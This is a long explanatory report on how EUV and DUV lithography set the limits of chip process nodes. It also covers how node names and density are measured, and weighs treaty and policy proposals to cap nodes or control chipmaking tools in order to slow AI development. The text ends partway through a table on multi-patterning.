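# Capping semiconductor process nodes through control of EUV lithography, chipmaking tools and leading-edge fabs

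## How chips are printed and what a process node is

A process node is a generation of semiconductor manufacturing, sold under a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". Each node fits more transistors, the switches that do a chip's computing, into the same area of silicon than the one before. Transistors on a newer node usually also run faster or use less power. Chip factories, or fabs, have moved from node to node since the 1960s, and the most advanced node in volume production is called the leading edge. As of late 2026, every leading-edge fab depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. Some writers on AI risk think a few governments could use that dependence to prevent further nodes from being developed and so keep computing power scarce.

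### How a fab builds a layer

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across in advanced fabs. The fab builds the circuit in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists seven steps for each layer.

First a deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor. A coating machine then spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film. The wafer next goes into the lithography machine, or scanner, which projects light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for this layer. Optics between the mask and the wafer shrink the pattern, usually to a quarter of its size. A scanner such as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* exposes a rectangle of up to 26 by 33 mm, then moves the wafer and exposes the next rectangle, until it has covered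 the whole wafer. The fab then bakes and develops the resist, which leaves some of the film bare and some protected. An etching machine removes the bare parts with reactive gases. On some layers an implanter fires ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties. Finally the fab strips off the remaining resist, and the cycle starts again with the next film.

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares the process to developing a photograph. The comparison is good because the scanner only marks where the etching machine will cut. A finished line on a chip therefore depends on light, resist, deposition and etching, and one of them can sometimes make up for a shortcoming in another.

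Fabs inspect wafers throughout the cycle, using light or electron beams to measure the printed features. They check for lines of the wrong width and layers misaligned with the layer below. ASML calls the combined result edge placement error. A single misplaced edge can make a whole chip fail, so these errors reduce yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The NXT:2050i can align its layers with those from an EUV machine to within 2.5 nm, roughly the width of a dozen silicon atoms. Lithography is the only step at which a fab can adjust the process chip by chip, so fabs use the inspection data to correct the scanner's settings.

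The whole process can take six months. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a modern 7 nm processor requires more than 80 lithography steps, of which only a dozen or so are the most critical. Fabs reserve their best scanners for those few and use older, cheaper deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for most of the others, so even the world's most advanced chips are made mostly with DUV.

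### What limits the size of a printed line

Chip patterns consist largely of parallel lines with gaps between them. The distance from one line to the next is the pitch. Half of that, the half-pitch, is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

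Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, so the industry has changed its light source several times. ASML's *Light & lasers* traces the sequence of wavelengths: 436 nm and then 365 nm from mercury lamps, 248 nm and then 193 nm from gas lasers, and finally 13.5 nm for EUV. The last step was by far the largest, shortening the wavelength by a factor of more than fourteen.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. It is the sine of the steepest angle at which light converges on the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer. In air the index is 1, so the aperture cannot exceed 1. Water has a higher index, and in 2003 ASML developed machines that hold a thin layer of it between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, this raised the aperture to 1.35. The method is called immersion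 lithography, and immersion DUV machines are the generation just before EUV. EUV machines work in a vacuum and have much smaller apertures of 0.33 in the standard model and 0.55 in the newer one, High-NA EUV. At those apertures, light reaches the wafer at up to about 19 and 33 degrees from the vertical, respectively.

The factor k1 stands for everything else. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes the main ways to lower it. One is to light the mask at an angle. Another is to shape the beam, which ASML's DUV machines do with an array of 4,000 small, individually controlled mirrors. A third is to use computer simulation to distort the mask pattern deliberately so that it prints correctly.

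None of this can push k1 below 0.25 in a single exposure, which ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* gives as the physical limit. The limit comes from diffraction. A row of evenly spaced lines splits light into separate beams, which spread wider as the lines get closer together. The sine of the angle between the central beam and its neighbour is the wavelength divided by the pitch. (This uses the pitch on the wafer and ignores the optics' fourfold reduction.) To form an image of the lines, the optics must catch at least two neighbouring beams, because one alone gives only even brightness. If light strikes the mask straight on, the central beam passes through the middle of the optics and its neighbour has to fit between the middle and the edge. The smallest pitch is then wavelength / NA, which makes k1 0.5. If the light comes in at an angle, the two beams can pass at opposite edges of the optics,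 which halves the smallest pitch and lowers k1 to 0.25. If the lines are any closer, the optics can't catch both beams.

At the floor, the arithmetic for the three kinds of machine is:

- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 nm
- High-NA EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 6.1 nm

Real machines do somewhat worse. The NXT:2050i reaches 38 nm with the most favourable beam shape and 40 nm with a more versatile one. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists 13 nm for the standard EUV machine and 8 nm for High-NA. Dividing these figures by wavelength / NA gives the k1 each machine achieves in practice.

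| Machine | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | Practical half-pitch | Practical k1 | Practical pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 | 76 nm |
| EUV | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 | 26 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 | 16 nm |

Immersion DUV has almost nothing left to gain from a lower k1, because its k1 is already only about 6% above the physical limit. EUV has more room to improve, with a k1 27% above the limit. If fabs lowered it to 0.28, the EUV machines they already own would print lines of about 11.5 nm with no change in wavelength or aperture, though resists and masks may not allow this.

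These numbers apply to a single exposure. Fabs can go below them by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or processing steps.

### Inside an EUV machine

Mercury lamps and the gas lasers in DUV machines don't produce light at 13.5 nm, so ASML had to find another source. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A stronger pulse then vaporises the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only about 1.4 mm apart.

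The next difficulty is getting the light to the wafer, because nearly everything absorbs it. Glass absorbs it, so lenses won't work, and air absorbs it, so the light has to travel in a vacuum. An ordinary mirror would absorb most of it. ASML's machines use mirrors with more than 100 thin layers, with thicknesses chosen so that the faint reflections from the boundaries between layers reinforce one another. The mask has to be a mirror as well.

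These mirrors must be much smoother than mirrors for visible light, because a bump too small to affect visible light is large compared with a 13.5 nm wave. ASML polishes them until any bumps are smaller than the thickness of an atom. The company says that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be one millimetre tall. The light also heats the optics, and a distortion of a few nanometres is enough to spoil chips, so small motors continually correct each element's position during exposure.

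High-NA machines use the same tin light source and wavelength as standard EUV machines but different optics. They need bigger mirrors, the largest a metre across, to take in a wider cone of light. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, a single exposure prints features 1.7 times smaller than the standard EUV machine can, which matches the ratio of their numerical apertures (0.55 to 0.33). Throughput falls with each step towards finer printing, from 295 wafers an hour on the NXT:2050i to 220 on ASML's best standard EUV machine and 175 on this High-NA model.

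### What a node name measures

The name of a process node, such as 3 nanometres, now has very little to do with the size of anything on the chip. Node names once referred to a real length, typically that of the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and later changed that to every two years. To fit twice as many into the same area, every length must shrink to about 0.7 of its former value, which is why the node numbers run 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2, with some rounding.

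Node names have kept to that schedule even though the lengths no longer do. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* says the two diverged at the 22 and 28 nm generations, around 2011, while other accounts put the split as early as 1997. No part of a "2 nm" transistor measures 2 nm. Industry roadmaps show the distance between neighbouring gates falling only from 60 nm at the "7 nm" generation to 45 nm at "2 nm".

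Chipmakers also found ways to raise density without finer printing. In most chips of the past decade, current flows through upright ridges of silicon, or fins, and designers can save space by giving each transistor two fins instead of three or four. They can also put the electrical contact on top of the working part of the transistor instead of beside it, or shrink the insulating break between neighbouring circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, moved from its "7 nm" process to its "6 nm" process, N6, mostly through such changes and kept the pitches the same.

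Node names are not comparable between companies either. Intel's "10 nm" process was about as dense as TSMC's and Samsung's "7 nm" processes, and Intel later renamed it Intel 7. The "A" in 18A, Intel's current process, stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, but nothing on the chip is designed to be 18 angstroms long.

A laboratory can still cut a chip open and measure its features under an electron microscope. Three lengths matter most. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires, usually quoted for the tightest wiring layer. Cell height is the height of the standard rows into which designers pack logic circuits. Transistor density, given in millions of transistors per square millimetre, reflects the combined effect of all three.

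The STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart two phone processors for the research firm SemiAnalysis and reported their measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* TSMC made one of the processors on N6, which uses some EUV. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which has no EUV machines, made the other on its N+3 process. The table compares the two chips' measurements with those for Intel's 18A. The 18A gate pitch and cell height are Intel's own figures, as Wccftech reported them.

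| | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, by name | "6 nm" | "7 nm" | "1.8 nm" |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | 50 nm |
| Cell height (densest cells) | 240 nm | 228 nm | 160 nm |
| Tightest metal pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 32 nm possible, 36 nm as sold |
| Million transistors per mm² | 107.7 | 113.4 | about 184 |

The STEEL Team and colleagues found SMIC's N+3 process to be 38% less dense than 18A, the process used for Intel chips now on sale, even though N+3 has the smaller metal pitch. Gate pitch and cell height account for nearly all of the gap. A circuit's area grows with the product of the two, which is about 13,000 square nanometres on N+3 (57 × 228) and 38% less, or 8,000, on 18A (50 × 160). N+3 is slightly denser than N6 because its gate pitch is the same and its cells are 5% shorter.

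Metal pitch does not appear in that product, but it matters because wires have to fit above the cells they connect. Chipmakers have ways to make more room for them. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes how Intel's 18A process brings power in through the back of the wafer. That leaves the whole front for signal wires, which can then be further apart.

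Density figures depend on which circuits are counted, though density still looks like the fairest way to compare nodes. The SemiAnalysis figures use the Bohr metric, which takes two standard logic circuits, a simple gate and a larger storage element, and weights them 60 to 40. TSMC quotes density for a hypothetical chip that is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits. Memory cells have barely shrunk on its latest nodes, so this mix shows slower progress than logic alone would. Some reference tables give 18A a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, almost a third more than the SemiAnalysis comparison implies.

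Tom's Hardware reports that, by TSMC's own measure, the company's move from "3 nm" to "2 nm" raised density by about 15% and speed by 10 to 15% at the same power. The density gain is much smaller than the doubling that the names imply. A cap would therefore prevent only a modest amount of progress, at least per node.

### Who was making what in late 2026

Three companies run leading-edge fabs. TSMC began volume production of its "2 nm" process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025, according to a notice on its website reported by TechSpot. The first iPhone processor made on N2, the A20 Pro, came out in September 2026, according to *蘋果A20 Pro首發台積電2奈米 封裝與散熱成關鍵* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. TSMC had scheduled two successors, N2P and A16, for the second half of 2026.

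South Korea's Samsung has its own "2 nm" process, SF2, and has used it to make a phone processor, the Exynos 2600. Samsung has had more trouble than TSMC. TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026) put SF2's yield at 50 to 60% in July, which means 40 to 50% of the chips were scrap.

Intel is producing laptop processors in high volume on its 18A node. It prints certain layers of some of these processors with High-NA EUV, and ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes these chips as the first logic products made in volume that way. Standard EUV machines can print the same layers with equal yields, so 18A does not yet need High-NA.

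TSMC, Samsung and Intel changed the shape of the transistor for the "2 nm" generation or the one before it. The gate used to cover a fin of silicon on three sides. It now wraps all the way around thin horizontal sheets of silicon, which reduces the current that leaks through when the transistor is off. The first "2 nm" products went into phones and laptops. TechInsights noted that, as of July 2026, none of them was a chip for AI data centres.

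## The proposal to cap process nodes and the argument behind it

A node cap is a rule that no fab may move to a more advanced node, including fabs in the countries that make the rule. Hardly anyone has proposed exactly that. People who want to slow AI by controlling chips have proposed many related measures, such as tracking new chips, limiting how many a fab may make, or refusing chips and tools to particular countries. These measures are easy to mistake for a cap, partly because, like a cap, they all depend on the same few companies.

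### Where the idea came from

The bluntest version of the proposal, and one of the earliest, came from Berglas, who argued between 2009 and 2012 for a moratorium on faster computers. Governments would make it illegal to build the chips, which would limit the computing power available to any AI. Berglas reasoned that a small team anywhere might write the last piece of an intelligent program, but nobody can make an advanced processor in a garage. The argument was modeled on nuclear fuel, which is much harder to make than a bomb is once someone has the fuel. Berglas later dropped the idea after concluding that nobody could restrict hardware effectively.

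That history comes from a footnote in Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), which develops the idea at much greater length. Moore's law is the doubling that Gordon Moore predicted. Branwen's concern was whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Branwen argues that emulation needs enormous computing power (the cited estimates run from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second), that computing on this scale requires Moore's law to continue, and that Moore's law depends on mass production in ever more advanced fabs. Because fabs are few, expensive and impossible to hide from a government, Branwen concludes that regulating them globally could delay emulation.

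The essay is an odd precursor to a plan to slow AI down. By its reasoning, slower hardware would make AI written from scratch more likely to arrive before emulation, because such AI may depend more on mathematical insight than on computing power.

Branwen imagines a body such as the UN Security Council withholding subsidies from chip research, regulating it or penalising it. If all research stopped, fabs could still find some savings in their existing processes, but prices would soon stop falling. This is close to a node cap, though Branwen does not specify a node or draft a rule. Branwen asks only whether the idea could work and does not argue that anyone should do it, since more expensive computing would slow economic growth and hurt poor countries in particular.

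Branwen has two main reasons for thinking Moore's law could be stopped. The first is that although it had held for some sixty years, nobody had seriously tried to stop it, and governments had subsidised it for much of that time. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how well it would survive opposition. The second is the history of nuclear weapons. Only eight countries had them 67 years after Hiroshima, and latecomers' bombs were crude compared with the best American and Russian designs. Branwen infers that the cutting edge of a technology is easier to suppress than old and simple versions. The comparison leaves out commercial incentives, though. Every company with a leading-edge fab makes its money from the next node, and there is no consumer market for warheads.

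The essay mentions EUV only in a quoted list of difficulties awaiting chipmakers after 14 nm. Ten years later, Yglesias (2022) moved the point of control from the fab to ASML in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*. Yglesias starts from competition between AI labs. A lab that adopts burdensome precautions, such as keeping its systems off the internet, risks losing to one that doesn't. Regulation normally solves this sort of problem, but American regulation would not bind Chinese labs, and China has its own chip designers and fabs. But every fab for modern chips needs ASML's EUV machines, which took 17 years and $9 billion to develop. Yglesias presents ASML as a means for regulators to extend their rules to AI developers everywhere. The aim is to change how labs behave, and fixing the node is neither necessary nor obviously helpful for that.

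Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, is the only writer here who asks for a limit on transistor density itself, mainly to save energy. Burns argues that the industry's obsession with packing transistors together has produced chips that run very hot and need elaborate cooling. Burns wants governments to decide how much computing people actually need and set a limit accordingly. The article doesn't specify the limit or how to enforce it, and leaves both to the "rough and tumble" of regulation.

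### What the treaty drafts would do to fabs

The most detailed texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed later that year. Both drafts ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

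Both drafts would let fabs keep making AI chips, except at plants that inspectors could not monitor. Inspectors would track each new chip from the fab to the data centre. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the whole supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the hardware for a superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth the loss of so many useful chips, since tracking looked feasible. The notes to the earlier draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if tracking fails.

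The drafts are stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips. Members may normally sell AI chips to one another, with a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines carry no such presumption, and in the later draft each one needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. According to Scher and colleagues, this is because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a country that acquires the means to make chips can keep producing them for many. They worry especially about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

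That rule could have almost the same effect as a node cap after a few years, though the draft doesn't describe it as one. It covers transfers within a member country as well as between members, and the draft's definition of chipmaking equipment includes lithography. China could therefore veto ASML's sale of an EUV machine to Intel, and the United States could veto a sale to China's SMIC. If each blocked the other's purchases, fabs would have to make do with the machines they already owned.

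Two more provisions limit chips directly. The later draft, unlike the earlier one, lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that fabs make each year, at a level high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth but too low for stockpiling. Both drafts restrict research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips" and into more efficient chip designs. A technical body would sort this research into a controlled class, which members may pursue under monitoring, and a prohibited one. If it prohibited fabrication advances, no member could lawfully develop a new node for AI chips. This research restriction is the closest that any of these proposals comes to a node cap drafted in legal language.

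The main reason for the cap is that a new node would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre with more efficient chips draws less electricity for the same work and is easier to conceal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement adds that better hardware makes it easier to train a potentially lethal AI. Scarcity is a lesser reason because the training limits count operations, so a faster chip does not entitle its owner to a larger training run, and it uses up more of the allowance of 16 H100s.

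Other work from the same group treats the industry's concentration as useful for surveillance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that at the manufacturing stage governments could watch for new fabs, restrict EUV machines and materials, inspect fabs to enforce a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs, check that new chips contain control mechanisms, or verifiably shut fabs down. It does not list a limit on the process node. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, because new chips are easier to track when they come from a few places. At a minimum, Barnett would have them allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections later. *Building the Pause Button*, from the campaign group PauseAI, calls ASML a fundamental choke point,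 but the measures it recommends to governments are licences for using AI chips, firmware that enforces the licences, and a map of where the chips are.

### The call for a moratorium

In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, asks for a much more drastic measure, a full halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres that train models. Harpaz starts from open models, which anyone can download and modify. By the estimates Harpaz uses, they trail the best closed models by roughly three to fifteen months. Researchers have stripped the safety training from one open model in under an hour for less than $2.50. So even if the leading labs are careful, less careful people will soon have equally capable models. Harpaz concludes that only a shortage of hardware can help, because code spreads freely and a data centre is easy to hide, while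 a leading-edge fab costs over $20 billion and depends on ASML.

The proposal would let existing chips keep running. Harpaz accepts that the halt would cost trillions of dollars, and proposes lifting it gradually once researchers can give real guarantees about how models behave.

Harpaz would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with fabs. An EUV machine prints phone processors as readily as AI chips, so refusing to sell one restricts both. A fab that already has its machines can also keep making AI chips until somebody forbids it. The halt would therefore depend mainly on the agreements with fabs. These would still let process nodes advance, because TSMC could develop a denser process for phones without breaking a ban on AI chips for training.

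### Five kinds of restriction

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state unless an international agency had found that the state was complying with the agency's safeguards. This is a form of denial, which means withholding chips or tools from others while one's own industry carries on. Present American and allied export controls are also a form of denial, but they target China and do not offer access in return for inspections.

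| Restriction | What it limits | Can the rule-makers' own fabs move to a new node? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node cap | How advanced a process any fab may use | No | Berglas's moratorium on faster chips |
| Capacity cap | How many advanced chips or wafers fabs make | Yes | The annual ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Production halt | All new chips of some kind | Yes, for other chips | Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* |
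| Monitored production | Where new chips go and what they do | Yes | Chip tracking in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Denial | Who may have chips or tools | Yes | The Secure Chips Agreement |

A node cap and denying China chipmaking tools both rely on control over ASML. The American Enterprise Institute wants tighter denial to preserve America's lead over China, whereas a node cap would require the United States to stop extending that lead. Evidence that denial has slowed SMIC suggests that the tools matter, but it doesn't show that Washington would accept the same restrictions on Intel.

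A capacity cap also leaves room for computing power to grow. If fabs may make a million chips a year and each generation of chip does more work than the last, the world's computing power keeps rising while the number of chips made each year stays flat. A cap on wafers would have the same gap, since a denser process gets more transistors out of each wafer. Holding computing power constant would require limiting both the node and the number of chips or wafers, or else setting the cap in operations per second, the unit MIRI uses to measure the size of clusters.

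### The argument for a cap, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out the complete case for a node cap. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. Governments can define a cap clearly enough to enforce it.
2. Making chips at smaller nodes requires EUV machines.
3. Nobody can replace those machines, or their essential parts, with a supply from elsewhere.
4. Governments can hold back the fabs that already own EUV machines.
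5. The governments that control the supply would act together.
6. The supply will stay concentrated for as long as the cap has to last.
7. A fixed node limits the computing power available for AI.

If all seven premises hold, a few governments could keep computing power scarce by freezing the node. The argument needs every one of them, so it can be weak even if each is plausible. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%. That figure is only an illustration, because the premises aren't independent. For instance, governments that cooperate closely would find it easier to restrain fabs.

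The other restrictions require less than a node cap does. Denial doesn't require an agreement to hold back one's own fabs. Harpaz's halt doesn't require a definition of where one node ends and the next begins. Monitored production depends heavily on the industry staying concentrated, but it can still work if a new node arrives every two years, as long as inspectors can track the chips.

### Four ways to write the rule

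A cap has to allow one generation of chip and ban the next. Regulators could draw the line using the node's name, measurements of the finished chip, the tools' specifications or the buyer's stated use for the tools or chips.

Both MIRI drafts use a node name to set their threshold, defining advanced computer chips as those made with processes at least as advanced as the 28 nm node. This does little harm there, because the definition mainly governs sales of non-AI chips and their equipment to countries outside the agreement. The threshold is also many generations behind the leading edge, so a dispute over whether a process is truly "28 nm" would concern old technology. A cap at the leading edge could be evaded if it relied on names, because node names no longer measure anything and chipmakers can change them freely. Under a cap at "2 nm", TSMC could keep improving its process for years and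 call every version "2 nm".

Measurements are harder to manipulate, provided the rule measures the right thing. Metal pitch is a single length that a laboratory can check, but a limit on it could ban the less advanced of two processes. A ban on metal pitches below 35 nm would prohibit SMIC's N+3 process, at 32.5 nm, but allow Intel's 18A, at 36 nm in the chips Intel sells, even though 18A fits in about 62% more transistors per square millimetre. 18A can also print wires at a 32 nm pitch, though Intel's products don't use it, so a regulator would have to decide whether the limit applied to what a process can do or to what its customers order.

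Gate pitch multiplied by cell height is a better measure, since it puts TSMC's N6, SMIC's N+3 and Intel's 18A in the right order. But it is still incomplete, because a fab can fit more circuits into a row by narrowing the insulating break between them, without changing either number.

Transistor density is probably the best basis for a cap because it reflects all these tricks, but it is hard to choose what to count. The published densities for 18A differ by 29% depending on the method, which is nearly twice the gain TSMC reports for its whole move from "3 nm" to "2 nm". An agreement would need to name one standard set of circuits and one laboratory method, and stick to them.

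Density has a major advantage for enforcement because outsiders can check compliance without entering a fab. Anyone can buy a phone and cut open its processor, as the SemiAnalysis team did with one made by SMIC. This doesn't work for chips that never go on sale, such as those a company or an army keeps in its own data centres.

Rules about tools apply earlier, when the tool is sold. The American Enterprise Institute argues for this approach to lithography exports because current controls depend on the node or end use that a buyer declares, so a fab can order a tool for older chips and then use it for newer ones. Its report cites SMIC's testing of an immersion DUV machine, designed for 28 nm chips, to make 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips through multi-patterning. The news story it links to describes that machine as Chinese-made, so no export rule would have stopped the test, but imported machines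 can be used the same way.

The institute's proposed remedy is to regulate tools by what they can do, using measurable properties: the wavelength of a tool's light, the aperture of its optics, whether it uses immersion, and its overlay accuracy, which is how precisely it aligns one layer with another. Overlay matters because the separate exposures in multi-patterning have to line up. A machine with poor overlay may print good 28 nm chips but be useless for splitting a finer pattern across two exposures.

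The proposal's departure from present practice is less clear than the report suggests. The report says in one passage that current rules go by node and declared use, and in another that they already apply performance thresholds, but only to designated buyers. The understanding that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reached in January 2023 reportedly used performance thresholds too. Existing controls seem to combine these approaches, and the change would be to apply low thresholds to every buyer in a country. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead ban sales of listed categories of tools to China.

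Buyers can also get around controls based on tool specifications. They can import a machine that falls below the threshold and upgrade it, which is why a US rule of December 2024 restricted software that unlocks settings useful for multi-patterning. Or they can buy the restricted parts separately, through other countries, and assemble the machine at home. The institute would extend the controls to essential components, though it thinks whole machines should come first because assembling one from parts is hard.

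Capability thresholds suit denial better than they suit a node cap. A government that wants to keep China from making 7 nm chips can refuse every tool that might help and accept that it will block some innocent purchases. A cap has to allow today's node and forbid the next, and no threshold on the scanner alone separates them neatly, because the same EUV machine can often print both. Standard EUV machines can print a 26 nm pitch in a single exposure, while the tightest wire pitch that 18A allows is 32 nm. A ban on High-NA EUV would therefore leave fabs considerable room to make smaller features with the machines they have. A ban on all EUV would reach further, but it would also take away the tools that fabs use for chips the cap permits.

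End-use rules are the easiest to write and, for tools, the easiest to evade, because they depend on what the buyer intends or says. They work somewhat better for chips. Scher and colleagues say inspectors can readily tell today's AI chips from phone chips because the AI chips have large amounts of fast memory and devote circuits to multiplying matrices. But they also acknowledge that no clear boundary separates AI chips from others, and they use a cluster's total computing capacity as the criterion instead.

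An end-use rule for process nodes would fail to achieve most of its purpose. The "2 nm" generation was first used in phones and laptops, not in AI data centres. If a treaty had reserved "2 nm" for non-AI uses, TSMC could have developed the process with money from phone makers, learned to run it at high volume, and been ready to make AI chips the day the treaty lapsed.

### Two wordings applied to TSMC's next node

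Suppose the governments concerned wanted to freeze chips at the level of N2, TSMC's "2 nm" process. Their lawyers might offer two drafts:

- *By name:* no fab may begin volume production on a process more advanced than the 2 nm node.
- *By density:* no fab may begin volume production on a process with a logic density more than 5% above N2's, as measured by an agreed laboratory method.

The 5% margin allows for measurement error. TSMC's A16 is the natural test because its name, which is in angstroms, puts it at 1.6 nm. N2P is a half-step that keeps the "2 nm" label. Intel's renaming of its "10 nm" process is the precedent for a change of label alone.

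| Process | Rule by name | Rule by density |
|---|---|---|
| A16, TSMC's next node | Illegal, until TSMC gives it a "2 nm" name | Illegal if more than 5% denser than N2 |
| N2P, a half-step | Legal, however much it improves | Legal if no more than 5% denser than N2 |
| N2 itself, sold under a smaller number | Illegal, though nothing has changed | Legal |

A rule based on node names misclassifies the relabelled process and makes A16 easy to misclassify. Governments could try to fix this by listing processes individually, as arms treaties have listed ships, but a fab can change its recipe without announcing a new process, so someone would still have to measure the chips.

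The density rule produces sensible results, but it needs careful drafting. It has to compare every new process with N2. If the agreement instead compared each process with the one before it, a company could take three steps of just under 5% and gain more than 15%, as much as TSMC's entire reported advance from "3 nm" to "2 nm".

The choice of circuits matters even more. TSMC's 15% refers to its hypothetical mixed chip, only half of which is logic. If everything on the chip shrank equally, the logic became only 15% denser. If "half" means half of the chip's area on the older node, and the memory and analogue parts did not shrink at all, the logic became about 35% denser. A negotiator who agreed to "15% denser" without specifying the circuits might therefore have allowed more than twice that increase in logic density.

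Even a well-drafted density rule would not limit transistor speed or energy use. TSMC's move to "2 nm" made transistors faster as well as denser, and the draft would permit a later process that increased speed or saved energy at the same density. The rule could in principle limit speed and power too, but both depend on voltage, temperature and chip design, so they make much worse legal thresholds than a count of transistors.

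Governments could therefore define a cap, though it would need a long technical annex and some performance gains would escape it. The more serious weakness is that a laboratory can measure a chip only after a fab has made it. By then the company has bought the tools, trained the staff and taken orders from customers who will lobby for an exemption. To stop a node before it exists, inspectors would have to monitor development inside the fab, or governments would have to withhold something the next node requires.

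## Whether smaller nodes require EUV machines

EUV machines are the obvious thing to withhold. PauseAI says that every top-tier AI chip is made with one, but it also reports on the same page that SMIC can make 5 nm chips with older DUV machines. If that is true, controlling EUV machines gives governments much less power over the node than proponents of a cap assume.

A single immersion DUV exposure cannot print pitches below 76 nm, so fabs without EUV rely on multi-patterning for finer features. In practice, chip cost and failure rates limit how small those features can be.

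### How multi-patterning works

The simplest form of multiple patterning exposes the same layer twice. Engineers split the pattern between two masks, each with every second line, so that the lines on each mask are far enough apart for the scanner to print. The fab prints the first mask's lines and etches them into a hard film under the resist. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches again. Two exposures at a 76 nm pitch give a finished pitch of 38 nm, and three give about 25 nm.

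The danger is that the second exposure will be misaligned with the first. At a 38 nm pitch, lines and gaps are each about 19 nm wide. If the second exposure is shifted 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 22 nm across the chip.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) produces two lines for each line printed in a single exposure. The fab prints a set of temporary lines, called cores, and deposits a thin film that coats their tops and sides evenly. A vertical etch then removes the film from horizontal surfaces but not from the sides of the cores. Dissolving the cores leaves two thin walls, called spacers, where each core stood, and the fab etches their pattern into the layer below. This halves the pitch, and the width of the lines depends on the thickness of the film rather than on the light used to print the cores.

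Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) forms spacers twice, using the first set as cores for the second. In an example on SemiWiki, an industry website, cores 120 nm apart produce lines 30 nm apart. Cores 76 nm apart, the limit for an immersion scanner, would produce lines 19 nm apart. In *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, chentfred gives 19 nm as the smallest spacing SAQP can achieve with immersion machines.

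### The pitches that each node needs

The most closely spaced wires on a chip are usually the hardest part to print. In TSMC's N6 process, they are about 40 nm apart, measured center to center. The industry's roadmap projected that this distance would shrink to about 30 nm at "5 nm", 24 nm at "3 nm" and 20 nm at "2 nm".

| Generation | Tightest metal pitch | With immersion DUV | With standard EUV |
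|---|---|---|---|
| "7 nm" | about 40 nm | Double patterning (floor 38 nm) | One exposure (floor 26 nm) |
| "5 nm" | about 30 nm | Quadruple patterning (floor 19 nm) | One exposure |
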